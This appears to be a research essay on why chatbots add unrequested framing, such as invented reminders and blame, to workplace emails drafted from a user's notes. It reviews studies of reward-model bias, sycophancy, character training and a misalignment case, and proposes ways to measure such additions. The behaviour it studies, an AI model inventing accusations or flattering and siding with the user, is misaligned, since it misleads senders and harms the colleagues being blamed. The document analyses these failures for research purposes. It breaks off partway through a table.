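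The type of text could also matter. A post of two or three sentences has little room for the other side, and asking for a more engaging version tends to encourage a stronger claim, whereas school-style essays are often expected to be balanced. This is also conjecture, because Tsirtsis and colleagues combined their three requests in the main analysis, and nobody has had a model write the same opinion as both a post and an essay.

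A chatbot changes the office worker's position if the draft says the company shouldn't rely on Dan's team and the chatbot returns a balanced paragraph. If the worker types only "thoughts on using Dan's team for April?", the chatbot may well produce a balanced paragraph that Maria mistakes for indecision, but the worker hadn't given it a clear recommendation to change.

### Hostility added and hostility removed

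Part of the second conflict comes from the word "hostility". The toxicity ratings that Chen and Chen used respond strongly to swearing and insults, while the lawyers are mostly describing accusations, which can be polite. A chatbot could remove the insults and strengthen the accusation in one edit. Suppose an employee writes, "My manager is a bloody idiot and he shouted at me on Tuesday." A chatbot might return, "My manager has engaged in a sustained pattern of intimidating conduct." The new sentence would probably score lower for toxicity because the swearing is gone. But the manager would much rather answer the original, which alleges only a single incident.

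Nobody has measured both in the same text, so this explanation is also untested. The essay about the car accident does show that it is possible, since GPT-5 mini added blame in calm, rather formal language that a toxicity score would be unlikely to detect.

The requests also differ, since Chen and Chen asked the models to polish a finished message, while an employee with a grievance may ask for a formal complaint, which needs an accusation. The same model could plausibly calm a message when polishing it and escalate it when turning it into a complaint. The lawyers also hear mainly about grievances that caused trouble, whereas Chen and Chen counted every message that the models agreed to polish. If a chatbot made nine angry complaints mild and turned a tenth, mild complaint into a list of legal claims, a lawyer would hear only about the tenth.

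Another idea, from Chen and Chen, is that polishing affects emotion much as an audio compressor affects sound. A compressor makes loud sounds quieter and can raise the overall level, so that everything ends up at a similar volume. This would explain how models can add emotional words to essays, as Abdulhai and colleagues found, while making a furious message harder to tell from a calm one. Chen and Chen's results for distress fit the idea. After Llama polished people's reactions to news stories, the trained reader's distress scores rose on average across all the reactions, and rose most for the calmest ones.

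However, Llama made even the mildest comments seem slightly less toxic, so compression gives no reason to expect a chatbot to turn a calm employee's notes into an attack. At most, the edited complaint might sound more upset than the employee was, and an HR officer could mistake that for a more serious allegation.

A simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give one model the same angry notes twice, asking once for a polish and once for a formal complaint, and then have people count the insults and unsupported accusations separately. If the wording of the request is the cause, the accusations should increase mainly in the formal complaint, while the insults should disappear from both versions.

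## Why instruction-tuned models add framing

The phrase "despite my repeated reminders" could have got into the email to Maria in several ways. Mentions of reminders may be common in emails about late work, or preference training may have rewarded fuller and more vivid drafts. The model may have sided with the worker against Dan, carried over a trait from its trained character, or reacted to how the worker phrased the request. All of these explanations could be true at once, but each predicts something different, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

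### Genre patterns

Pre-training teaches a model what usually comes next in a given kind of text. Understanding AI notes that base models are especially good at imitating broad character types that are common in their training data. Given 143 words of a recent article, a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 recognized the journalist who wrote it, but imitated the journalist poorly when it tried to continue the piece. An exasperated colleague or an upbeat team leader is presumably much easier to imitate, because so many people have written like them.

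Emails about lateness are probably also unrepresentative of late deliveries. People seldom write to a manager about a file that came two days late unless earlier files were late too, and by then they have often sent reminders. Leadership emails typically move from a setback to thanks and then to an opportunity. A model that has learned these patterns could add the reminders and the opportunity to two sentences of notes, and the additions need not reflect a judgment of Dan.

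If this is right, additions should increase as the notes get less detailed, and the additions to the same facts should differ between a complaint and a routine update. The additions should appear even before preference training. They should also be similar across models from different companies, since those models learn from much of the same public text.

Röttger and colleagues' findings fit two of these predictions. Thinner notes led to larger changes, and the average shifts for Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT were almost identical, at 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points. But the companies behind all three also use preference training, which could instead explain the similarity.

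The best evidence on workplace writing concerns politeness. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, gave four models pairs of requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One request in each pair was more polite, with politeness markers 7 to 60 times as frequent, but the resulting documents did not differ significantly in politeness. They infer that models match politeness to the task and genre, not to how the user asks. Chatbots may add reproaches to complaints for the same reason, but the study did not count accusations.

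GPT-5 mini invented causes for the car accident in a student's essay. These also look like a stock plot, though the model may only have misapplied the student's general remarks about drivers.

Pre-training can't be the whole explanation. In Liao and colleagues' peer-review experiment, recent GPT models added unsupported qualifications, but Claude and DeepSeek hardly did. All these models have presumably learned from many cautious scientific papers, so the difference probably comes from later training.

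That later training may also pass on patterns of its own. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company fine-tunes models on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. If an earlier chatbot wrote some of the example emails, a new model could learn that chatbot's habits as part of how emails are written.

### Preference training

A rater who compares two drafts of the email may well choose the one with the reminders, because it sounds like a real situation and the invention is easy to miss. Preference training then makes similar drafts more likely. A small example with hypothetical numbers shows that this can happen even if raters dislike inventions. A real reward model would give only the totals.

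| | Plain draft | Same draft with "despite my repeated reminders" |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and completeness | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Vividness | 0 | +0.8 |
| Unsupported phrase | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total score | 2.0 | 2.3 |

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula for turning scores into preferences. The probability that a rater prefers one draft to another is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first draft's score minus the second's. Here d is 0.3, so raters would prefer the embellished draft in about 57% of comparisons.

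Training can turn that slight advantage into a strong habit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard theory, in which a fully trained model produces each draft with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β). β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If the model originally embellished one draft in five and β is 0.1, the score difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds of embellishment by e³, or about 20. The odds rise from 1:4 to about 5:1, so the model now embellishes about 83% of its drafts.

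A developer might instead leave the model unchanged and have the reward model pick the best of four drafts. At least one of the four would contain the phrase 59% of the time, so the user would get an embellished draft that often.

A penalty of 1.2 would reverse the result, and the trained model would embellish fewer than one draft in a hundred. But raters can only penalize inventions they notice. If they noticed only four in ten and deducted 1.2 points for each of those, the average penalty per invention would fall back to about 0.5.

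Researchers have found biases of roughly this kind in real reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to questions to increase one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared the choices reward models and AI judges made with those people made. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the one with a list 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

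Chatbots may add motivational rhetoric partly because it is vague. The reward models tended to choose vague answers much more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements attract fewer penalties in the training data because they are harder to prove wrong. The line about turning a setback into an opportunity, for example, is harder to prove wrong than a delivery date.

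Raters' preferences don't fully explain the framing. In the rewritten pairs, people's choices had a slight negative correlation with the five features (r = −0.12), while a strong reward model's choices had a positive one (r = 0.36). In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model may learn a small imbalance like this and exaggerate it.

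Two other studies found a similar bias towards padding. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language among the features that may raise one reward model's scores without good reason. In *BiasScope* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B, acting as a judge, tended to favour elaborate detail ("repeated reminders" is an example) even when it made an answer no more relevant or accurate.

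Reward models also seem to score confident answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the correct answer expressed doubt, their accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Such a model would presumably also prefer "We are on track for Friday" to "I think we can probably make Friday".

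The bias towards length is less consistent. An older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalized them, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

A reward model's bias affects users only if the chatbot learns it. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a small Llama model with one of the newer reward models, with and without a penalty for long answers. The model trained without the penalty expressed no more confidence than before. Adding the penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. A developer who penalizes long emails might therefore get shorter ones that sound more certain.

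So changing the reward changed the attitude, but the ordinary reward did not. One possible reason is that the Llama model had already learned much of its confidence during earlier instruction training.

None of these studies used emails, and none measured vividness or invented blame. Röttger and colleagues think chatbots' upbeat confidence most likely comes from optimizing for human raters. The writers in their study did usually prefer the chatbot's paragraph, but the study did not test what causes the confidence. The effects of preference training are also hard to separate from those of pre-training, because a reward model usually starts as a pre-trained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models keep some of the values they learned in pre-training.

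### Sycophancy

Only the worker is in the conversation, so a model that tends to agree with the user may strengthen the worker's side of the story. If sycophancy is the cause, the additions should favour whoever is asking. Given the same facts, the model would blame Dan in an email written for the worker and excuse the delay in one written for Dan.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on people's accounts of their own behaviour. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. Across three sets of prompts, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, which seems to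 mean percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who either imagined a conflict or discussed a real one from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic replies made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. In the conversations about real conflicts, sycophantic replies raised people's belief that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%, compared with non-sycophantic replies. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

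An adviser shouldn't always agree with the user, but an email is supposed to give the sender's side. The worker doesn't need a draft that argues Dan's case. Agreement becomes a problem only when the draft goes further than the worker did. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure this, because their models replied to users rather than writing on their behalf.

Their experiments do suggest an indirect route. Participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% apologized or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic chatbot reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. The participants wrote these letters themselves, so the chatbot had changed what they wanted to say. If the worker complains to a chatbot about Dan before asking for an email, the worker may by then believe the harsher version, in which case the blame in the draft would no longer be unrequested.

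Preference training may be one source of sycophancy. Participants in the experiments rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality. The five reward models Fein and colleagues tested favored a user's wrong suggestion on 24–63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

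On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. Three days later the company began to withdraw it. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Most tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

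Fuelling anger sounds a lot like what lawyers describe in grievances. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The earlier version gave more balanced responses, so something in the update caused the change, though not necessarily the ratings. The company's account is also about replies to users, not text that users went on to send.

Sycophancy can't easily explain edits that work against the user. A sycophantic model should strengthen whatever view the user holds, yet models also turned anti-feminist posts into feminist ones and took the hostility out of angry comments. Sycophancy better explains exaggerated complaints than softened ones.

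### Trained character and values

Developers also train chatbots to have a consistent character. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic taught Claude to associate itself with statements such as "I have a deep commitment to being good". This trait suits Claude's own replies, but the same model also writes emails for other people. If the trait carries over regardless of genre or user, an email could sound warmer or more principled than its sender.

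Traits can spread from one task to another. Understanding AI describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model then sometimes praised Hitler or wished for humanity's destruction in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training requests said that the insecure code was for educational purposes. The researchers argue that training on a narrow task also teaches a model to imitate the sort of character who would do it. Sharan Maiya, who led work on an open-source version of character training, told Understanding AI that "every piece of fine-tuning is character training".

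Warmth can have side effects too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training also made models more sycophantic. The study's instructions for making an answer warmer were to keep every fact but add reassurance, encouragement and an inclusive "we". An email written this way might well end with "together we can turn this setback into an opportunity". OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, that qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects".

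But a warm tone is different from agreement. Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately in one experiment, and a friendly, human-like style did not significantly change how right people felt they were. A chatbot could therefore still exaggerate the user's side of a dispute after a developer removes its cheerful closing lines.

The cause of moral framing is harder to trace. When Qwen3 32B turned a sexist post about a presidential candidate's age into praise of experience, a value learned in training may have overridden the request. *BiasScope* reports a related tendency in Qwen3-8B, which as a judge sometimes favoured answers that challenged a stereotype over direct, factual ones. If a developer used such a judge to score drafts, it could reward moral messages that the sender never asked for. Tsirtsis and colleagues' study offers some evidence against explaining the framing by learned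 values, because the opinions that models stated only partly matched the direction of their edits.

There is little evidence that character is a separate cause. Developers can use preference training to shape a model's character, so the effects of the two may be difficult to tell apart even in principle. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT also come from companies with different ideas about character, yet they changed readers' impressions by almost the same amount. The best counterargument is that all three companies presumably want a friendly and helpful assistant, and that this shared part of the models' character affects the text they draft. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one model different characters and asking each to draft from the same notes.

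### The user's own wording

A chatbot may also respond differently to the same task depending on how the user phrases it. Van Koevering and Field tested this with 427 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters). They had GPT-4 write two versions of each request. One contained features that linguists have found to be more common in women's writing, including hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words such as "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was direct and avoided these features. Since the study varied only the phrasing, its results should apply equally to men who hedge.

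GPT-4 wrote more formal documents in response to the direct requests. Both GPT-4 and three smaller models also tended to use longer words and write less readable text, with the clearest differences in emails and job applications. Adding a man's or a woman's name as the sign-off had almost no effect.

Copying the style of the request can explain only part of the difference. The complexity of the request accounted for at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of GPT-4's response, and usually much less. For the formality of emails, the figure was 3.7%.

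Van Koevering and Field also examined the internal activity of a small Llama model. A simple classifier using this activity was 98.8% accurate at identifying which version of a request the model had received, and 71.7% accurate at identifying whether the sign-off name was a man's or a woman's. Swapping in the activity from the direct request changed the model's predictions, most of all in the early layers. But the two requests contain different words, so a swap would change the predictions somewhat anyway.

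The consequences for the sender are uncertain. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports that an AI judge usually considered the documents from direct requests more authoritative and competent, but a standard measure of confidence and social authority in the same study showed no significant difference. Van Koevering told Dunham that British spelling or slang might, in theory, also affect what a chatbot writes.

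The pairs were not perfectly matched either. In one published example, the direct request begins "Compose an email" and the other begins "Let's compose an email together". The response to the second opens with "I'd be happy to help you", which is addressed to the user and isn't part of the email. If the researchers scored such openings along with the documents, the documents would look less formal than they were. Human checkers judged that 57 of 60 rewritten requests kept the original task, but found the rewrites somewhat less realistic than real requests.

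Formality is not the same as framing, and the study did not count accusations or encouragement. But a worker who types "Maybe we could let Maria know about the figures?" may still get a different email from one who types "Write to Maria about the figures", and neither would have reason to suspect it.

### Separating the causes

The wording of the request is the explanation with the best experimental support. When Van Koevering and Field changed the wording, the formality of the documents changed. Liao and colleagues' instruction about peer review changed how much doubt a text expressed, which is closer to framing. Röttger and colleagues randomly varied how much material each writer supplied, so we can conclude that thin notes cause larger changes. It is still an inference that models fill the gaps with stock plots.

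Experiments on training are less directly relevant to workplace writing. A length penalty made a small model more confident, and training for warmth made models more sycophantic, but these tests did not involve messages for a user to send. The GPT-4o withdrawal reversed several changes at once, so it does not isolate the effect of any one of them. Cheng and colleagues' experiments establish how sycophantic advice affects people, but not what makes a model sycophantic. The evidence that a model's values shape its edits is only correlational. None of this work counted invented accusations in workplace emails.

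A better test would compare copies of one model saved before and after each stage of its training. Researchers would give every copy the same few hundred sets of facts, some as short notes and some as full drafts, and ask for both routine updates and complaints. Each set would come once from the worker, once from Dan and once from a colleague with no stake in the matter. People with the notes in front of them would then count the unsupported accusations and the added encouragement, because each cause predicts a different pattern in those counts.

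| Cause | What the counts should look like |
|---|---|
| Genre patterns | Accusations appear before preference training, mostly in complaints and from short notes |
| Preference training | Additions increase after this stage, and drafts that contain them get higher reward scores |
| Sycophancy | The worker's drafts blame Dan, and Dan's drafts excuse him |
| Trained character | Encouragement increases after character training in every genre, whoever asks |
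| User's wording | Counts change with the phrasing of the request, even when the facts stay the same |

The base model can't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would have to prompt it differently, perhaps by first showing it a few pairs of notes and finished emails. If those emails were plain, though, the model might write plainly only because the examples did. The version saved after supervised fine-tuning is a more practical starting point, although it may already have learned some framing from the example answers it was trained on.

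Comparing a model before and after preference training also wouldn't show which part of the reward was responsible. To find out, researchers could train several copies from the same starting point and change one part of the reward each time, as Lamparth and colleagues did with length. They could train one group with the ordinary reward and another with a reward adjusted so that vividness didn't increase it. If invented reminders increased only in the first group, the reward for vividness would be the likely cause. The researchers would need to count other additions too, because a model no longer rewarded for inventing reminders might start using harsher verbs.

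## How added framing can be measured

To test any of these causes, researchers have to count what a model adds, and two people who count the additions in the same email should get roughly the same number.

### Labelling a draft against the notes

The most direct way to measure added framing in a message drafted from notes is to have a coder (a person who labels text according to written rules) split the draft into units that each make one claim or express one attitude. The coder then marks each unit as supported by the notes, conventional for the genre, or unrequested, and classifies each unrequested unit as fact, blame, moral judgement or encouragement. The draft to Maria has eight units.

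| Unit | Label | Type | Severity (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi Maria" | Conventional | | |
| "Despite my repeated reminders" | Unrequested | Fact | 2 |
| "once again" | Unrequested | Fact | 2 |
| "failed to deliver" | Unrequested | Blame | 1 |
| The figures arrived on Thursday, two days late | Supported | | |
| The client report will go out on Monday | Supported | | |
| "therefore" (the delay caused the new date) | Supported | | |
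| "I am confident that together we can…" | Unrequested | Encouragement | 1 |

Four of the eight units are unrequested, a rate of 50%. Without the greeting, the rate is four of seven, or 57%. The second figure is better for comparing chatbots because a model could lower the first by adding courtesies. The lateness counts once, although the draft mentions it twice.

The types overlap. The reminders are an invented fact, but they also make Dan's team look worse, and so does "once again". A coder who could choose only one type per unit would record a single unit of blame, although three of the four additions count against Dan's team. Letting a unit have two types is safer. This draft contains no moral judgement, such as "It is only fair to the client that we all respect deadlines."

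The result also depends on how the coder splits the text. The last sentence could be two units, one for the confidence and one for calling the delay an opportunity, which would make the rate five of nine. Coders should therefore agree on the units before labeling them. It also helps to report the number of additions along with the rate, since the same four additions would be only 25% of a 16-unit email.

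Severity needs its own score because a rate counts all additions equally. If one five-unit draft adds only "We're all excited to see the results" and another adds only "Dan ignored the deadline on purpose", both have a rate of 20%. In the table, a score of 1 means that the sender might be embarrassed, 2 that the sender would have to correct a claim, and 3 that the wording could damage someone's reputation or start a formal process. The severity scores for the draft to Maria total 6, with a maximum of 2. If "This amounts to misconduct" replaced the motivational close, the rate would still be 50%, but the total would be 8 and the maximum 3.

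This method can't detect omissions, because it covers only what is in the draft. To find them, the coder has to split the notes into pieces and check what happened to each one. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) has a rubric for summaries that researchers could adapt. It measures whether a summary represents a document's main claim faithfully or changes, weakens, corrects or avoids it. A faithful summary has to keep the claim's original strength, even if the claim is false. The same rule would catch an edit that turns "we shouldn't rely on Dan's team" into "it may be worth exploring other options". But the rubric allows a summary to leave out peripheral details, which is riskier in an email. "Two days late" could look peripheral, but it is the only reason Maria gets for the new date.

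### Counting changed words

Labelling thousands of texts by hand is expensive, so researchers often use automatic measures. Many of these compare an edited text with the original, which makes them a poor fit for emails drafted from notes. Editing intensity, as Chen and Chen define it, is the share of the original's tokens that don't survive the edit. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which Abdulhai and colleagues used, compares how often each word occurs in the two texts. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, then

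JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 when both texts use the same words equally often, and 1 when they have no words in common.

Suppose a user's draft says, "The March figures for Dan's team came two days late." Dan's team was waiting for the figures, so someone else caused the delay. The table gives both measures for four possible edits, counting each word as one token.

| Edit | Effect on blame | Editing intensity | JSD |
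|---|---|---|---|
| "came" becomes "arrived" | None | 10% | 0.10 |
| "for" becomes "from" | Dan's team is now at fault | 10% | 0.10 |
| "once again" goes in before "came" | Implies a pattern | 0% | 0.09 |
| "Dan's team received its March figures two days late." | None | 30% | 0.26 |

Neither measure distinguishes the first two edits, though only one adds an accusation. Editing intensity doesn't detect the added "once again", because every original word is still there. Both measures give their highest score to a harmless paraphrase. JSD also doesn't depend on word order, so it is zero between "Dan was waiting for Priya" and "Priya was waiting for Dan".

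These measures are more useful for showing how heavily an editor changes a text. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, most students' own revisions had a JSD of about 0.2 to 0.3 from their first drafts, while Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476. *MixDetect* (2026) instead estimates which words an AI has edited and how much. On the same student essays, it scored the AI-edited version higher than both of the student's own drafts in all 86 cases. So it responds to AI editing specifically, but its score doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from a false accusation.

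Emotion word lists can show what kinds of words a text contains. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links English words to eight emotions, such as anger and trust, and to positive or negative sentiment. A program counts the matches in each version. LIWC, a similar tool, has more than 90 categories. All five versions of the sentence about Dan's team would probably score much the same, since none of the changed words expresses an emotion. A simple count also scores "I am not angry" as angry.

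### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Embeddings are sensitive to shared wording as well as meaning, so a harmless paraphrase can still lower the similarity.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined automatic checks that use cosine similarity to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". The two instructions had a similarity of 0.9608, and the check would have flagged the rewrite only below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. Some of the hardest to detect weakened an obligation, for example from "must" to "should",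 and a chatbot might soften a recommendation in the same way.

Frias explains that people can reverse a sentence's meaning by changing one word, but must replace most of its words to paraphrase it. The edits to the sentence about Dan's team follow the same pattern. However, the test sets were small and had a single annotator. The choice of model also matters, because two of the nine embedding set-ups were fairly good at telling reversals from paraphrases when both shared the same amount of wording with the original.

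Embeddings often get wrong who did what, which matters for blame. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". Its word order is closer to "The tiger bites the snake", which reverses the roles, than to the correct paraphrase, "The snake bites the tiger". *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) found that embedding models had more trouble with swapped roles than with an added "not". Accuracy was also about 15–16% lower for paragraphs with one wrong sentence than for single sentences. *ALEE* matched English texts with translations, so the drop may differ for English emails. If it is similar, one changed sentence would be easier to miss in a long email than in a short one.

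Even researchers who use the same embedding model can reach opposite conclusions. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three leading models rewrite 300 personal stories. The rewrites' average similarity to the originals ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, and van Nuenen concluded that the models had mainly changed the style rather than the content. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model and concluded that chatbots change what people mean.

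Van Nuenen compared the rewrites' similarity to the originals with the similarity of random pairs of texts, which was only 0.22. A rewritten story about a road trip will nearly always be closer to the original than a story about a wedding is, so this comparison shows little more than that the rewrites kept the same subject. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' edits with the students' own, which is a better test of whether a chatbot changes too much. Someone still has to read the texts to see which claims changed.

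### Opinions and impressions

Tsirtsis and colleagues score texts on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Directional bias is the edited text's score minus the original's. Suppose a chatbot edits three posts, and their scores go from 0.30 to 0.45, from 0.60 to 0.70 and from 0.80 to 0.75. The changes are +0.15, +0.10 and −0.05, so the average bias is about +0.07.

Opposite changes can cancel out in an average. If one post's score goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and another's from 0.8 to 0.5, the average change is zero, although the chatbot has made both writers sound neutral. The average size of the changes, which is 0.3 here, would reveal this.

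Tsirtsis and colleagues scored texts with five classifiers, which compare a text's embedding with those of human texts for and against the topic. Embeddings have trouble with small but decisive words, so the scores may be wrong when a text's stance depends on such words. The classifiers also need labelled examples for each topic, and no such collection exists for emails about a particular colleague. In an office study, people could instead rate from 0 to 100 how much each message blames a named colleague.

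Retention measures how well readers can still judge what senders feel after a text is edited. It is the correlation between readers' estimates and senders' actual feelings when readers see the edited text, divided by the same correlation when they see the original. In an invented example, four colleagues write about a late delivery, and readers rank them from least annoyed (1) to most annoyed (4).

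| Sender | Actual rank | Readers' rank, original email | Readers' rank, edited email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.8 for the original emails and 0.4 for the edited ones, so retention is 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%. Chloe was fairly annoyed, but after the edit she seems the calmest of the four.

If the chatbot had made all four sound furious but kept them in the right order, retention would be 100%, so Chen and Chen also plotted readers' estimates after editing against their estimates before. A slope of 1 would mean that the edit preserved the differences between messages. When Llama 3.1 8B polished the messages, the slope for toxicity was 0.59 among the milder ones and only 0.06 among the most hostile. Chen and Chen also retrained their model reader on polished text, which recovered 39% of the lost correlation.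 A person who gets used to polished messages could presumably correct for some of the change, but not most of it.

Retention has two other weaknesses. The ratio becomes unstable when readers judge the originals poorly, and for empathy, three of the four models appeared to keep more than 100% of the signal. Chen and Chen also took the "actual" state from people who had read the original message, not from the sender, so a worker who hid their anger well would count as calm.

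Blind reader ratings, which Röttger and colleagues used, are the closest of these measures to what happens when Maria opens an email. They can capture impressions that no word list covers. But a reader who hasn't seen the notes can't know that the worker never sent any reminders. The 29 attributes in that study also concern the writer and the writer's opinion, so they would not measure harm to a third person such as Dan.

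### Tests of minimal editing

Requests to correct only the grammar are easier to test because they have something close to a right answer. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes the task as correcting what is clearly wrong without making the text more fluent. The usual benchmarks treat a wrong change as worse than a missed error. Their score, F0.5, combines precision (P, the share of changes that are right) with recall (R, the share of errors fixed), and gives precision more weight:

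F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Suppose a text has ten errors. One system makes eight changes, of which six are right, and scores 0.71. Another makes 20 changes, of which nine are right, and scores 0.50. The second system fixed more errors, but it also made 11 changes it shouldn't have.

Researchers call this over-correction. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) found it in all seven models tested. When the prompt simply asked for corrections, precision was often below 45%, so more than half the changes didn't match the benchmark's answers, though some may have been acceptable alternatives. With a much more detailed prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.32 out of 100 on one benchmark, 0.38 points below the best single model trained specially for the task.

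*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026), a study of computer code, suggests a way to test for added framing. The researchers planted one or two bugs in each of 400 working programs, so they knew the smallest repair that would work. They measured the size of each edit by counting the tokens inserted, deleted or replaced and dividing by the length of the longer version. Excess edit distance is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest repair. One program needed a change to only one line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

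The same approach would work for an email with planted errors. "Dans team sent the March figures on Thursday, two days late" needs one change in 11 words, or 0.09 changes per word. If the chatbot returns "Dan's team once again sent the March figures on Thursday, two days late", it has made three changes in 13 words, or 0.23 per word, so the excess is 0.14. Unlike editing intensity, this measure counts the added words.

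Zhu and colleagues checked their measure against the judgments of three experienced programmers, who compared pairs of repairs and chose the one more faithful to the original. The measure agreed with the majority in 96.9% of decided cases. But in a separate check of repairs with a large excess, about 18% of the clear cases were valid alternative fixes, and prose probably allows even more alternatives. Neither this measure nor F0.5 distinguishes a harmless synonym from an added accusation, so a test of framing would still need annotators to label the extra changes.

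### Baselines, repeats and judges

A chatbot's error rate is hard to interpret without a human error rate to compare it with. A human assistant who drafted the email to Maria might also write "failed to deliver". Abdulhai and colleagues used the students' revisions as a human baseline, but those students were revising their own work after feedback and could change their minds. For email, a fairer baseline is a draft by another person who gets the same notes and instruction as the chatbot.

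Researchers also need to know how much scores change without any editing. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) scores paper abstracts on several qualities, including framing, before and after editing. Abstracts that started below the median for framing rose from 33 to 50 on average, while those above it fell from 76 to 64. Editing seems to have pulled the framing towards the middle, though some of the change may be chance, as with the least confident writers in Röttger and colleagues' study. Scoring some unedited abstracts twice would show how much of the change is chance.

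Researchers need more than one draft per request, because a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. If a model invents reminders in one draft out of five, a researcher who collects five drafts has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none. If an accusation appears in one draft out of 20, the researcher needs 59 drafts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Style seems to vary less than this. Van Nuenen had models rewrite 50 stories three times and found a median consistency of 0.83 out of 1 across the style measures. Connectives (words such as "because") scored only 0.66, which matters because they often assign causes and so affect framing. Tsirtsis and colleagues collected five responses to each of three requests for every post. The 15 edits of a post aren't independent evidence because they share an original, and the statistical model accounted for this.

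Agreement between coders should be corrected for chance. Suppose two coders each mark 40% of units as unrequested and agree on 85% of all units. They would agree on 52% by chance, so Cohen's kappa, the usual corrected figure, is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. Even good coders will disagree on some units, but the sender can settle some of these cases by saying which additions they would have deleted.

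A chatbot used as the coder may share the biases of the chatbot that wrote the draft. If it treats a hopeful last line as normal in an email, it will label the line conventional. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that model judges favour their own work even on yes-or-no criteria that a program can check. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models. In a test of medical chat, judges were more biased on criteria that count against an answer. A criterion for added framing, such as "contains blame that the notes don't support", would be of this kind.

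A panel of different judges reduced the bias in Pombal and colleagues' study but didn't remove it. When a panel agrees about an email, it may also be because the models share preferences that people don't. Nguyen and colleagues found that more capable models agree with each other more about which workplace emails succeed, though even the best agreed only moderately (about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement).

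A model judge is safer to use for a narrower task. Researchers could ask it to quote the words in the notes that support each unit, and a simple program could check that the quoted words appear there. People would then decide whether each quotation supports its unit, which unsupported units are conventional, and how serious the others are.

### A test for workplace emails

A good test would separately vary the detail in the notes, the conflict in the situation and the instruction, so that researchers could tell which leads to added framing.

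| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Detail | Two bare facts; the same facts with reasons; a finished draft |
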